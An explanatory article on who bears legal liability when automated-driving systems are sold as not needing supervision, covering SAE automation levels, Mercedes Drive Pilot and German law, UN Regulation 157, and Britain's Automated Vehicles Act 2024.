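# Who is liable when a seller says automation no longer needs supervision

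## Supervision, handover and the kinds of liability

Most automated systems that do tasks people used to do, such as driving a car, come with an instruction to keep watching them. When one causes harm, the person whose job was to watch is usually the first held responsible. Some sellers now tell customers that they may stop watching. A liability transfer occurs if responsibility for harm then moves from the user to the maker or seller, whether by law, contract or public promise. The transfer is often only partial, and sometimes it never happens, because the seller's statement, the terms of an official approval or contract, and the question of who finally pays are separate matters that buyers easily confuse. Regulators and courts have dealt with the problem most concretely in cars, but it also arises with medical software and with AI agents, programs that take actions such as sending payments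 on a user's behalf.

### One crash, told twice

Liability can depend heavily on what the seller said about supervision, as a hypothetical crash shows. A car is moving through a motorway jam at 40 km/h in daylight, with its automated system steering and braking. A motorcycle ahead stops, the software fails to recognise it, and the car hits it. The rider breaks a leg and misses months of work, with losses totalling €200,000. The driver was reading the news on a phone and did not brake.

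In one version the car has supervised automation, which means the system does the task while a person must watch continuously and correct it. The manual tells the driver to keep watching the road. This driver didn't, and a driver who had been watching would probably have braked in time. The police, the rider's lawyer and the insurers all look at the driver first, and the maker's best defence is the instruction in its manual.

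In the other version, the maker has told buyers that in daytime motorway jams, at up to 60 km/h, they may look away until the car signals them to take over. Those conditions were met, and the car gave no signal. The driver did what the maker had said was safe. It is hard to call that careless, so the rider's lawyer pursues the maker instead.

The software error and the phone are the same in both versions. The seller's statement matters because it changes what a reasonable person in the driver's seat would do and what the public may expect of the car. Real disputes can be messier, since a seller may suggest in an advertisement that the driver can relax but require in the manual that the driver keep watch.

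### Who watches and who takes over

Engineers describe the difference between the two cars with a scale from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, with the driver supervising throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system also handles anything that goes wrong under its set conditions, and a Level 5 system does so wherever a person could drive. The level depends on which feature is running, so one car can offer Level 2 on the open motorway and Level 3 in a traffic jam.

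The distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for liability. In SAE International's current *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), Level 2 makes "continual driver supervision necessary", while Level 3 requires human driving only after an alert or an evident malfunction. SAE warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions, which contain much more.

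A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise only some of the hazards on the road. The driver has to notice the rest and react to them. A Level 3 system (conditional automation) also monitors for hazards. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) calls the person in the seat a "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise but must be able to resume driving when the system prompts them. The earlier *J3016* (2018) illustrates how someone can be ready without watching by giving the example of a fire alarm, which people can notice without having listened for it. The user is also expected to respond to obvious mechanical trouble without an alert. They should feel the car lurch to the left if part of the steering breaks, and act, but they are not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

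Operating limits are the conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a system is designed or approved to work. Engineers call them the operational design domain. Systems at both levels have these limits. At Level 2, the driver decides whether the conditions suit the system. Under the 2021 definitions, a Level 3 system has to check its own limits and must not run outside them. If the invented crash had happened in fog, the Level 2 driver would have made a bad decision by switching the system on, whereas a Level 3 system designed only for clear weather should not have started.

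The takeover request is the system's signal that the person must resume control within a set time. SAE calls it a request to intervene and gives no figure in seconds. Under the 2018 edition, the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, while the 2021 edition requires that the user get "sufficient time" to respond. If nobody responds, a Level 4 system brings the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 3 system doesn't have to be able to do this, although some can in favourable conditions, such as when there is an empty hard shoulder. SAE still counts a Level 3 user who falls asleep as the fallback, even though the car may then be unable to stop safely by itself.

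The maker decides which level a system has. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests can establish the level, and levels are "assigned, rather than measured". They reflect what the maker designed the system to do and what role it gave the user. That role depends on both the design and the instructions to the user, so telling people they may look away is part of what makes a system Level 3. In a footnote, SAE adds that makers may set the operating limits for business reasons, including revenue and risk management. So it seems that a maker with a very capable system can keep calling it Level 2 and leave the duty to watch with the driver.

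People can use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) very differently from how its label suggests. It is a Level 2 system, and the driver remains responsible throughout. But one Uber driver in San Francisco estimated relying on Tesla's driver assistance about 95% of the time, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

None of this settles who is liable. SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", and its document imposes no requirements; those come from regulators. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Approval under these regulations does not by itself decide who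 pays the motorcyclist, and a maker can put "Level 3" in a brochure without it.

### The kinds of liability

Several separate duties go under the name of liability, and one crash can set off all of them.

Traffic offences and criminal liability are matters between a person and the state. The penalties are fines, driving bans and, after a death, possibly prison. A maker's promise to cover every cost of a crash would not spare the driver a prison sentence. In the supervised version of the crash, the driver faces penalties for using a phone and failing to watch the road. In the unsupervised version, the answer depends on whether the legislature has changed the traffic rules, because a seller's claim does not change them. Germany changed its rules in 2017, and a person using a Level 3 system there may turn away from the road. In California, TechSpot notes, texting at the wheel remains illegal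 even while driver-assistance software controls the car. TechSpot has also reported a manslaughter charge against a Tesla driver whose car crashed into a Texas home in Full Self-Driving mode.

Negligence is harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person normally has to prove it, and the remedy is money. A seller's statement shifts this kind of liability most easily, because following the maker's instructions is strong evidence of care. It is weaker evidence if the driver had good reason to doubt the instructions, for example because the car had failed to detect two motorcycles that week.

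In Germany and a number of other countries, the vehicle's keeper (the person who runs it and usually owns it) is also strictly liable, which means owing compensation without any proof of carelessness. This liability comes from running a car at all, so it matters little whether a person or a computer was steering, and the keeper owes the rider money in both versions. American states generally have no equivalent, so the rider must show that somebody was careless or that the car was defective.

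Product liability is the maker's duty to compensate for harm caused by a defective product, in many legal systems without proof of carelessness. Courts commonly ask how safe people could expect the product to be, which depends partly on what the maker told them. If a maker describes a car as safe to ignore in traffic jams and it then hits a motorcycle in one, the car looks defective. The rider has a harder case if the maker told drivers to supervise the car. The rider's lawyer could still argue that the warnings were too weak, or that the maker should have foreseen drivers reading their phones and built the car to stop them.

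When more than one party is to blame, many courts apply comparative fault and divide the responsibility by percentage. Suppose a court assigns 70% of the responsibility for the supervised crash to the driver and 30% to the maker. The driver then owes €140,000 of the €200,000, and the maker owes €60,000. In some places the rider may collect the whole sum from either of them and leave the two to divide it between themselves afterwards, which matters a great deal if one of them has no money.

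Contracts and insurance then change who ultimately pays. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. If the maker has given one to the driver, the rider can still sue the driver, who can then recover the money from the maker as far as the indemnity's exceptions and the maker's finances allow. Similarly, an insurer pays the rider and may afterwards try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

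Mercedes-Benz, which has sold a Level 3 system in Germany, describes the law there as a combination of driver, keeper and manufacturer liability. A driver who fails to take due care is liable along with the keeper, and the manufacturer may also be liable if a product defect caused the damage. The company calls this a balanced distribution of risk, though it is one of the parties sharing that risk.

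If the second version of the crash happened on a German motorway, the seller's statement would probably protect the driver from being found negligent or guilty of an offence. It would not change who compensates the rider. The keeper, quite possibly the same person as the driver, would still owe compensation, and the keeper's insurer would pay it. The insurer would then decide whether to pursue the maker, which would mean proving a defect in software that the maker understands far better than anyone else. If the insurer decided that this wasn't worth the trouble, the maker would pay nothing for a crash that its own system caused.

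All of this changes if the car sounded a takeover request, say six seconds before the impact, and the driver was slow to look up from the phone. Once the request sounded, the driver was no longer permitted to look away, so the failure is, at least formally, the driver's.

### Blame without control, and freedom without care

That driver may become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human operator who has limited control but takes the blame (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

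Elish's main cases come from nuclear power and aviation. In the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, control-room operators mistakenly shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a key tank, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. While the plane was still high enough to recover, the stall warning went silent because the computer rejected the readings as too extreme. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the alarm came back on.

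The closest parallel to Level 3 is in how regulators certify autopilots. Elish writes that an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets the specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot keeps its certification and the failure is treated as the pilot's. A takeover request can shift blame from a car maker to a driver in the same way. The driver has to take over when driving is most difficult, after paying little attention to the road. Pilots' awareness similarly tends to fall as automation increases.

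A crash in Arizona in March 2018 suggests this isn't confined to aircraft. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system drove. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and the driver pleaded guilty to a criminal charge of endangerment in 2023.

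Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, and explicitly not about legal liability. Its cases illustrate a mechanism but can't show how common it is. In one case, when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, lawsuits and press reports blamed the machine and its maker rather than its operators, who had no way of knowing about the fault unless patients complained of pain. So people near a failing machine sometimes escape blame, at least where their lack of control is obvious. A driver with a steering wheel and a brake pedal will find it harder to show that they lacked control.

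The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, wants regulators to prevent responsibility from passing to the user while an automated system is driving, as its advocacy director argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). According to the same statement, drivers who mistake assistance for self-driving may trust it too much and pay less attention.

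The opposite worry is that a user who will never have to pay may stop taking care, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Even at Level 3, the user has to check that the car is fit to drive, choose whether to switch the system on, stay awake and respond to requests to take over. Fear of injury gives users in a car some reason to take care, but not users whose automated system can only hurt other people. Makers can also monitor users. Tesla uses a camera inside the car to check whether the driver is watching the road, and SAE International describes this kind of monitoring as a remedy for over-reliance at Levels 2 and 3.

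Moral hazard applies to makers as well. A company that can always blame an inattentive driver has less reason to improve its software or tone down its advertising. The law can deter both parties. It can free the user from blame for what the system does while driving and still hold the user to account for falling asleep or ignoring a takeover request. How fair that is depends a lot on the length of the warning, because a user who ignores an alarm for forty seconds has been careless, but one who gets two seconds may not have had time to respond.

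## Mercedes Drive Pilot: what the maker promised and what the law required

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was a Level 3 option on the S-Class and EQS saloons, for use in slow motorway traffic. It normally gave drivers ten seconds' warning before they had to take over. In March 2022 motoring journalists reported that Mercedes would accept legal liability for crashes while the system was on. The approvals that let the company sell it contain no such promise, and Mercedes's own account of the law is much more cautious than those reports.

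### What regulators approved

The ten seconds come from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), the international standard for automated lane keeping systems. The original version covers cars travelling at up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Within those limits, the system must do all the driving and manage every situation, including its own failures. It must not cause any "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collision. For situations without a specific test, the standard is a "competent and careful human driver".

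The system also has to recognise when a person needs to take over. If it can foresee the reason, such as the driver's motorway exit, it must request the takeover early enough for the car to stop before getting there. For roadworks, bad weather or a load falling off a lorry, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. Any film playing on the car's built-in screen cuts out at once. Within four seconds the warning must escalate and include something the driver can feel, and the system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does nothing, the car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights flashing. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning this stop, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin immediately. The UN rules are stricter here than SAE's definition of Level 3, which doesn't require an automatic stop.

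A driver may read the news but not sleep, because a camera or other sensor has to confirm that the driver is able to respond by detecting signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it can't confirm at least two of these signs within 30 seconds, the car warns the driver, and a takeover request follows no more than 15 seconds later.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), in force since January 2023, raised the top speed to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during its emergency stop so it can get out of fast traffic. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h. The system must avoid a pedestrian who walks across in plain view only at speeds up to 60 km/h. Above that, it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

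Germany approved Drive Pilot in December 2021 for mapped motorways at speeds below 60 km/h, according to Quick in *Mercedes accepts legal liability for Level 3 Drive Pilot system*. It was the first Level 3 system approved under the UN regulation. Since 2025, Germany has allowed it to drive at up to 95 km/h, but only behind another vehicle in the right-hand lane, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

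In June 2023 California became the second American state, after Nevada, to let Mercedes sell Drive Pilot. The California DMV (2023) announced the permit, the state's first for selling or leasing self-driving cars to the public. The permit limited Drive Pilot to daylight, to 40 mph (64 km/h) and to highways in five regions, plus Interstate 15 towards Nevada. It ruled out city streets, construction zones, flooded roads, and heavy rain or fog. Before Mercedes would activate the system, each owner had to watch a video about what it could do and how to switch it on and off. The video presumably makes the roads safer, and it also makes it harder for an owner to argue after a crash that nobody had explained the limits.

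Mercedes had to certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied that they were safe, and to show insurance or a bond of $5 million. The insurance or bond helps ensure there is money for a victim who wins a claim, but it doesn't make the claim easier to win. The UN regulation has even less to do with compensation. A maker that breaks its rules is penalized by losing the approval.

Mercedes had begun selling cars with Drive Pilot in the United States by April 2024. Under the right conditions, their drivers could legally scroll through TikTok or put on mascara, as Jones (2024) reported in *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S*.

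### Where the liability promise came from

The reports of March 2022 originated with *Road & Track*, an American car magazine that Mercedes had invited for a ride in a prototype. According to the magazine, drivers are "no longer legally liable" for what the car does from when they activate the system until it switches off. That statement covers only the driver, who can escape liability without the maker taking it on. Loveday (2022), in *Mercedes To Accept Liability When Autonomous Drive Pilot Is Engaged*, nevertheless concluded from it that Mercedes would be 100 percent responsible for a crash. Loveday also repeats quotations from two Mercedes managers, neither of whom mentions liability. One talks about getting certification in California and Nevada, and the other about which states might copy their rules.

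Quick, who also relied on *Road & Track*, wrote that Mercedes would be liable for any accident that occurred while the system was engaged, whether or not the driver was paying attention. Other reports described a narrower promise. Hope (2022) wrote in *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* that the company would accept blame if a fault in Drive Pilot caused the accident. WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* refers to "technological malfunctions". The British website Driving.co.uk gave the most detail, reporting in *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars* that Mercedes would not be responsible for drivers who neglected their own duties, or for any crash caused by a driver failing to take over in time.

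The two promises lead to different results if the car runs over debris that no sensor on the market could have detected in time. The broad promise covers the damage because the system was on, but the narrow one doesn't because nothing malfunctioned.

Mercedes-Benz's own legal page contains neither version. It was last updated in May 2024, when Drive Pilot was on sale in both Germany and the United States. The company writes that liability "depends on the individual case" and that the manufacturer may have to pay if a product defect caused the damage. It adds that this "applies to both automated and conventional vehicles". By this account, Mercedes is liable for a defect in Drive Pilot on the same basis as for a defect in the brakes.

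The narrow promise added very little, because product liability already covers harm from defects. At most, it might have embarrassed Mercedes into settling a clear case quickly. The broad promise would have added a lot, because victims and insurers would no longer have needed to prove a defect, which is usually the hardest part of a claim against a maker. But it doesn't appear in the UN regulation, in California's published conditions or on Mercedes's legal page. Mercedes could have written it into its sales contracts, but none of these reports mentions such a term. A remark to journalists is also a weak basis for a lawsuit, particularly for an injured motorcyclist who never bought anything from Mercedes.

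In 2022, according to Quick, Mercedes believed that its willingness to bear liability would help it win over American regulators. Volvo had made a similar pledge in October 2015, when its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. He was speaking in Washington, where he urged the American government to adopt national rules for self-driving cars. The pledge cost Volvo nothing over the following decade, because the company sold no car that let its owner stop watching the road.

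### What German law asks of the driver, the keeper and the maker

Germany settled most of the legal questions before Drive Pilot existed, when it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017. The amendment was meant to give consumers and the car industry certainty about when a driver may look away, according to an official evaluation published by the Deutscher Bundestag.

Under the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the person who switches on the system still counts as the driver, even with no hands on the wheel. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. They must do so without delay if the system prompts them, or if they notice, or obviously should notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The Act sets no time limit in seconds. It also does not give the driver the immunity that British law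 provides, or make the maker responsible for traffic violations, as China does under its Level 3 permits.

The maker does have to make one binding statement, declaring in the system description that the car meets six technical requirements, such as being able to obey traffic rules and recognise when a person needs to take over. The statement covers what the car can do and isn't an offer to pay, but if it is false, it could help prove a defect.

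After a crash, German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. A Drive Pilot user would have to show that they used the system within its limits and didn't miss a takeover request. The keeper is strictly liable, and the only general defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste note that a fault in the car's automation normally doesn't qualify.

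Germany caps a vehicle keeper's strict liability, and a victim whose losses exceed the cap has to prove fault or a product defect to recover more. The 2017 amendment doubled the cap for automated driving to €10 million for personal injury, as the law firm CMS explains in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. Somewhat oddly, the legislature responded to the maker's software taking over the driving by raising the potential liability of the keeper, and so of the keeper's insurer.

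German law requires the car to record its position, when and for how long the system was on, and any takeover requests. The United Nations rules add the reason for each request, any collision the car detects, and the software version, with times accurate to within a second. They don't require a record of what the sensors detected. An investigator can tell from these records whether the car or the person was driving and whether a warning sounded, but not necessarily why the software missed a motorcycle. Mercedes may well keep more data, and if it does, an insurer has to get the best evidence from the company it wants to sue.

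### A motorway crash under these rules

This example moves the crash from the previous section to a German motorway. A car in Drive Pilot mode hits a motorcyclist, whose losses come to €200,000, while the driver, who is also the keeper, is reading the news. The analysis below is an interpretation of the statutes, and courts could disagree with it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste warn that separating the liability of keepers, drivers and makers is still complicated and depends on the facts of each case.

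In the simplest version, conditions are good, the system fails to recognise the motorcycle and no warning sounds. Negligently injuring someone is a crime in Germany, so the police would probably investigate the driver. But the driver did what the law allows, and the log is evidence of that. German criminal law punishes individuals and not companies, so to pursue anyone at Mercedes, a prosecutor would have to find a particular engineer or manager who had been careless, and quite possibly nobody would be convicted.

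The rider claims directly from the keeper's insurer, which pays the €200,000 and can then try to recover it from Mercedes. The insurer has a decent argument, because the UN regulation requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary road user at any speed at which it operates. But such claims take a long time and often fail, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, because software errors are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. Under the broad promise, Mercedes would have owed the €200,000 without an argument about defects.

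Now suppose the system asked the driver to take over because of roadworks ahead, but the driver kept reading for twelve seconds. The car had just begun its emergency stop when it hit the rider. The driver has broken the duty to take over without delay and could face a criminal charge. The insurer still pays the rider, because German motor liability insurance covers a careless driver as well as the keeper. The driver is therefore more likely to face a fine and a higher premium than a bill for €200,000.

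The insurer's claim against Mercedes is weaker in this version but could still succeed, because the system has to keep driving safely after the takeover request and minimise the risk to others while it stops. If a court found a defect and assigned 25% of the responsibility to Mercedes, the insurer would recover €50,000. Under the promise as Driving.co.uk described it, Mercedes would owe nothing if the missed takeover caused the crash. A crash six seconds after the request would be harder to judge, because the driver's duty has begun but the car is still driving, and under the UN rules it normally can't start its emergency stop for another four seconds.

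Use outside the system's limits should be rare, because the car has to refuse to switch the system on in the wrong conditions and request a takeover if conditions change. But if thick fog rolls in, the sensors miss it, and the driver sees it and goes back to the phone, the driver could again face a charge, since the system was obviously no longer suitable. The insurer again pays the rider, and it has a fairly good claim against Mercedes for at least part of the money, because the system should have detected the fog too. That claim would be much weaker if the driver had tampered with the monitoring camera, because a maker has to guard against foreseeable misuse but probably not against every trick an owner might invent.

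In Germany, the rider receives €200,000 from the same insurer in every version, so the maker's promise was never likely to matter much to victims, though it would have mattered to insurers. In California, where keepers aren't strictly liable, the promise could have mattered to the rider directly.

A new EU directive should make defects easier to prove. It expressly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to show. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so Drive Pilot cars already on the road stay under the old rules.

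### The retreat from Level 3

German courts may not see many of these cases, because the two companies with Level 3 approval have stopped offering Level 3 systems. Mercedes announced when it presented its new S-Class in January 2026 that it would fit no more of them for the time being. BMW, which had sold its system since 2024, dropped it from the 7 Series at about the same time. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste collected these details, partly from press reports.

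| | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | S-Class, EQS | 7 Series, i7 |
| Top speed in Germany | 95 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Extra cost to the buyer | about €6,000 | about €6,000 |
| Reported reasons for withdrawal | High cost compared with actual demand | High cost compared with demand; expensive sensors and computers; few situations in which to use it |

Nobody outside the companies knows how many buyers chose the option, but its price and limits help explain why many didn't. For €6,000, a BMW driver could look away only in motorway traffic below 60 km/h, and had to drive or supervise the rest of the time. Both companies have gone back to Level 2 systems. Mercedes's new one is designed for dense city traffic and country roads, where Drive Pilot never worked.

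Going back to Level 2 returns the duty to watch to the driver, which helps the maker after a crash, whether or not the cost of liability was the reason for the change. The legal department of the Wissenschaftliche Dienste lists the unsettled division of responsibility between insurers and makers among the biggest challenges for automated cars in Germany. It reports that accident costs are expected to shift towards makers, which could affect prices.

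The companies didn't list liability among their reasons, but that is only weak evidence that it didn't matter, since a carmaker has little to gain from telling customers it fears lawsuits. A rough calculation is stronger evidence. Suppose an S-Class owner pays €500 a year for liability insurance, Drive Pilot does a tenth of the driving, and it causes about as much damage per kilometre as a person would. Crashes in Drive Pilot mode then cost about €50 a year. Paying for all of them would cost Mercedes €500 per car over ten years, compared with the €6,000 it charged for the option. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be very wrong for ordinary crashes to make the product unprofitable. A cautious company might still worry about a software error that affected every car at once, or a large American jury verdict, either of which could cost far more.

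Mercedes's other plans also count against the theory that liability drove the withdrawals. It was aiming to have Level 4 robotaxis based on the S-Class in service with business customers in Germany in 2026. A robotaxi has no driver to share the blame, so a company concerned mainly with avoiding liability would be unlikely to start with robotaxis. However, a taxi operator can negotiate with Mercedes over who pays, and can spread the cost of the equipment over many more hours of use than a private owner can. High costs and weak demand seem enough to explain the withdrawals, though liability may have been a minor factor.

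General Motors, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that it would introduce eyes-off motorway driving in 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. GM does not appear to have made a public promise like Volvo's about who would pay for crashes. If it does make one, buyers should check whether the promise is in the purchase contract, whether it covers crashes without a proven defect, and whether it still applies after a takeover request sounds.

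## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: immunity for the user, offences for misleading sellers

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the user of an officially approved self-driving car from prosecution for the way the car drives, and requires a named company to answer for the driving instead. Drivers will therefore not have to rely on a carmaker's promise about liability. The Act also makes it a crime to market a car as self-driving without that approval. But most of the Act is not yet in force, and as of December 2026 no car in Britain appears to qualify for the immunity.

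Much of the Act's design comes from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the report of a four-year review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland.

### One approval, several consequences

Almost everything in the Act depends on whether the transport secretary has authorised the car. To qualify, a car must have a feature that lets it travel autonomously, safely and legally. Travel counts as autonomous only if the car's equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the car or the road "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 system needs a driver to monitor it in this way, so it fails the test however well it drives. A Level 3 system can pass, but the authorisation must specify the feature's operating limits, which might restrict it to motorways or daylight.

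Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how it drives. This may be the carmaker, a software developer or a joint venture between the two. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and must make sure the car continues to pass the test. A public register will show which company is responsible for each car, so insurers won't have to work out whose software was driving.

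The company answers mainly to the government. If the car runs a red light, the government can impose a financial penalty on the company, order it to put things right, or suspend the car's authorisation, but the company isn't prosecuted for the traffic offence. One traffic violation is enough to justify a suspension. The company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The offence is more serious where death or serious injury occurs, and senior managers can be personally liable. These offences fill gaps left by older ones such as fraud and corporate manslaughter, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024).

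The user's criminal liability therefore doesn't simply pass to the company. If bad software kills a pedestrian and the company has been honest with the government, quite possibly nobody has committed a crime, although a human driver who made the same mistake might go to prison. Withdrawing a faulty system from every road at once probably does more for safety than punishing one driver, but the victim's family may still find the outcome hard to accept.

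Sellers may also use certain words only for authorised cars. If the government suspends an authorisation, the company loses the right to use those words, and users lose their immunity unless they could not reasonably have known about the suspension.

### What the user is immune from

Section 46 of the Act defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in an authorised car with the self-driving feature on and is in a position to take control, but isn't controlling the car. In practice this is the person in the driving seat. Some authorised cars will need nobody in that seat, and a licensed operator will have to oversee their journeys.

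Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". This immunity covers speeding, careless driving and causing death by dangerous driving, as well as the car's use of its lights and indicators. It also covers some offences that occur just after the user takes over. For example, if the car drifts towards a barrier and the user grabs the wheel a second before impact, they are immune as long as they drive as well as a careful and competent driver could in that second.

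For everything else, section 49 treats the user as the driver. The user must still be fit and qualified to drive, so a drunk user can be prosecuted for being drunk, but not for how the car drove. The user also remains responsible for insurance, the car's roadworthiness and children's seat belts. The Department for Transport says using a mobile phone is still prohibited. The driver in the earlier example, who was reading the news on a phone when the car hit a motorcyclist, would be immune from a charge of careless driving but could face a penalty for using the phone.

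Section 48 lists the exceptions. The user has no immunity for unpaid tolls, or for bad parking if they chose to get out and leave the car there. They also have no immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself outside its operating limits, or if they know that someone else has done so. They keep their immunity if the feature runs outside its limits because of its own error.

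A user who climbs into the back seat is no longer in a position to take control, so they stop being the user-in-charge. The law still treats them as the driver, but they lose immunity for what the car does next. The Act also creates an offence of using a car with nobody in a position to control it and no licensed operator overseeing it, with a more serious version if the car kills or seriously injures someone.

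### When a transition demand runs out

British law calls a takeover request a transition demand. The Act sets no minimum time, but the government must require makers to give the user enough time to prepare and take control. The car has to keep driving safely in the meantime, give a second signal when the time is up, and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

Suppose an authorised car gives its user ten seconds to take over, and the user ignores the demand. If the car hits a motorcyclist after six seconds, the user is immune because the period has not ended. If it does so after twelve seconds, the user is no longer immune and can be prosecuted like any other driver. In Germany, where the driver must take over "without delay", the driver could face a criminal charge even if the crash happened after six seconds.

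An exception applies if the car handles the end of the period badly. For example, if the authorisation requires the car to slow to a stop with its hazard lights on and it accelerates instead, the user is immune from any resulting offences. This makes it harder for a company to use a takeover request to shift the blame for its own failure to the user.

British and German law also differ when the vehicle issues no transition demand. A German driver who sees thick fog roll in must still take over. The Law Commissions considered the German rule and concluded that users should have no duty to respond without a demand. Under the Act, a user who notices the fog and does nothing therefore keeps the immunity. It seems a bit perverse to let someone ignore a danger they can see, but a duty to respond to obvious dangers would invite arguments after crashes about what the user should have noticed, and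 a user who has to keep checking for fog isn't free to look away. The commissions were also concerned that users might intervene dangerously.

In court, the user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If the user claims the car mishandled the end of the period, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of the evidence will be in the car's data. The Act lets the government require companies to record data and share it with public authorities and businesses such as insurers. It doesn't mention sharing data with the user, who may depend on what the prosecution discloses.

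### The insurer pays first

The immunity covers offences and penalty charges but not claims for compensation. An injured motorcyclist in Britain normally has to prove that somebody was careless, because British law, unlike German law, does not make a vehicle's keeper strictly liable. If the person in the driving seat was lawfully looking away, the motorcyclist might have nobody to sue except the carmaker.

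Parliament had already dealt with this in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim directly, without the victim having to prove that anyone was at fault, as the Law Commission explains in *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*. The person in the driving seat can claim for their own injuries too. Ordinary compulsory insurance covers only harm to other people, so a driver who causes a crash can't claim on it for their own injuries.

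The insurer may then recover the money from whoever was responsible, but only by winning a claim under ordinary negligence or product liability law. Being the authorised self-driving entity doesn't automatically oblige a company to reimburse insurers. As in Germany, an insurer that can't prove a defect bears the loss, which it will probably pass on to motorists through higher premiums.

Recovering damages could be difficult. The Law Commissions identified problems with how British product liability law treats software, but did not consider it essential to fix them before self-driving cars arrived. The new EU directive that makes defects easier to prove does not apply in Britain.

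Victims can lose some of their compensation if they were partly to blame. A user gets nothing if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate. If an owner failed to install an update that the owner knew was critical to safety, the insurer can refuse to cover the owner's injuries. Other people hurt in the crash still get paid, and the insurer may pursue the owner for some of the cost.

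### Two marketing offences

The Act's criminal offences for sellers don't require a crash or an injury. Section 78 reserves certain "protected terms" for authorised vehicles. A business commits an offence if it uses one to promote or supply any other vehicle, provided that the message is aimed at people who might drive it and could foreseeably reach drivers in Great Britain. The same applies to vehicle equipment, including software. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the wording misled anyone. The offence also covers wording similar enough to be mistaken for a protected term, such as a slight misspelling.

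Section 79 covers any commercial communication likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally, whatever words it uses. An advertisement with a picture of a car moving with nobody driving can be enough. The offence also applies to advertising for other products, so an insurance company that used the same picture could be guilty.

Courts must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot drive itself safely and legally. A carmaker therefore can't defend itself under section 79 by proving its system is excellent. If it believes the car can drive itself, it has to apply for authorisation, and accept the obligations that come with it, before telling customers so.

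The defences differ in ways that matter to sellers:

| | Protected terms (section 78) | Confusing communications (section 79) |
|---|---|---|
| Must confusion be likely? | No | Yes |
| Wording had nothing to do with automation | A defence | No separate defence |
| Seller took all reasonable precautions | A defence only if the message was aimed solely at people outside Great Britain | A defence |
| Business did not make or supply the product, did not write the message and had no reason to suspect an offence | A defence | A defence |

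The defence for unrelated wording protects a firm that advertises "self-drive van hire", where customers clearly drive the vans. A newspaper that prints a carmaker's illegal advertisement can usually rely on the defence for outside businesses, at least until the regulator warns it.

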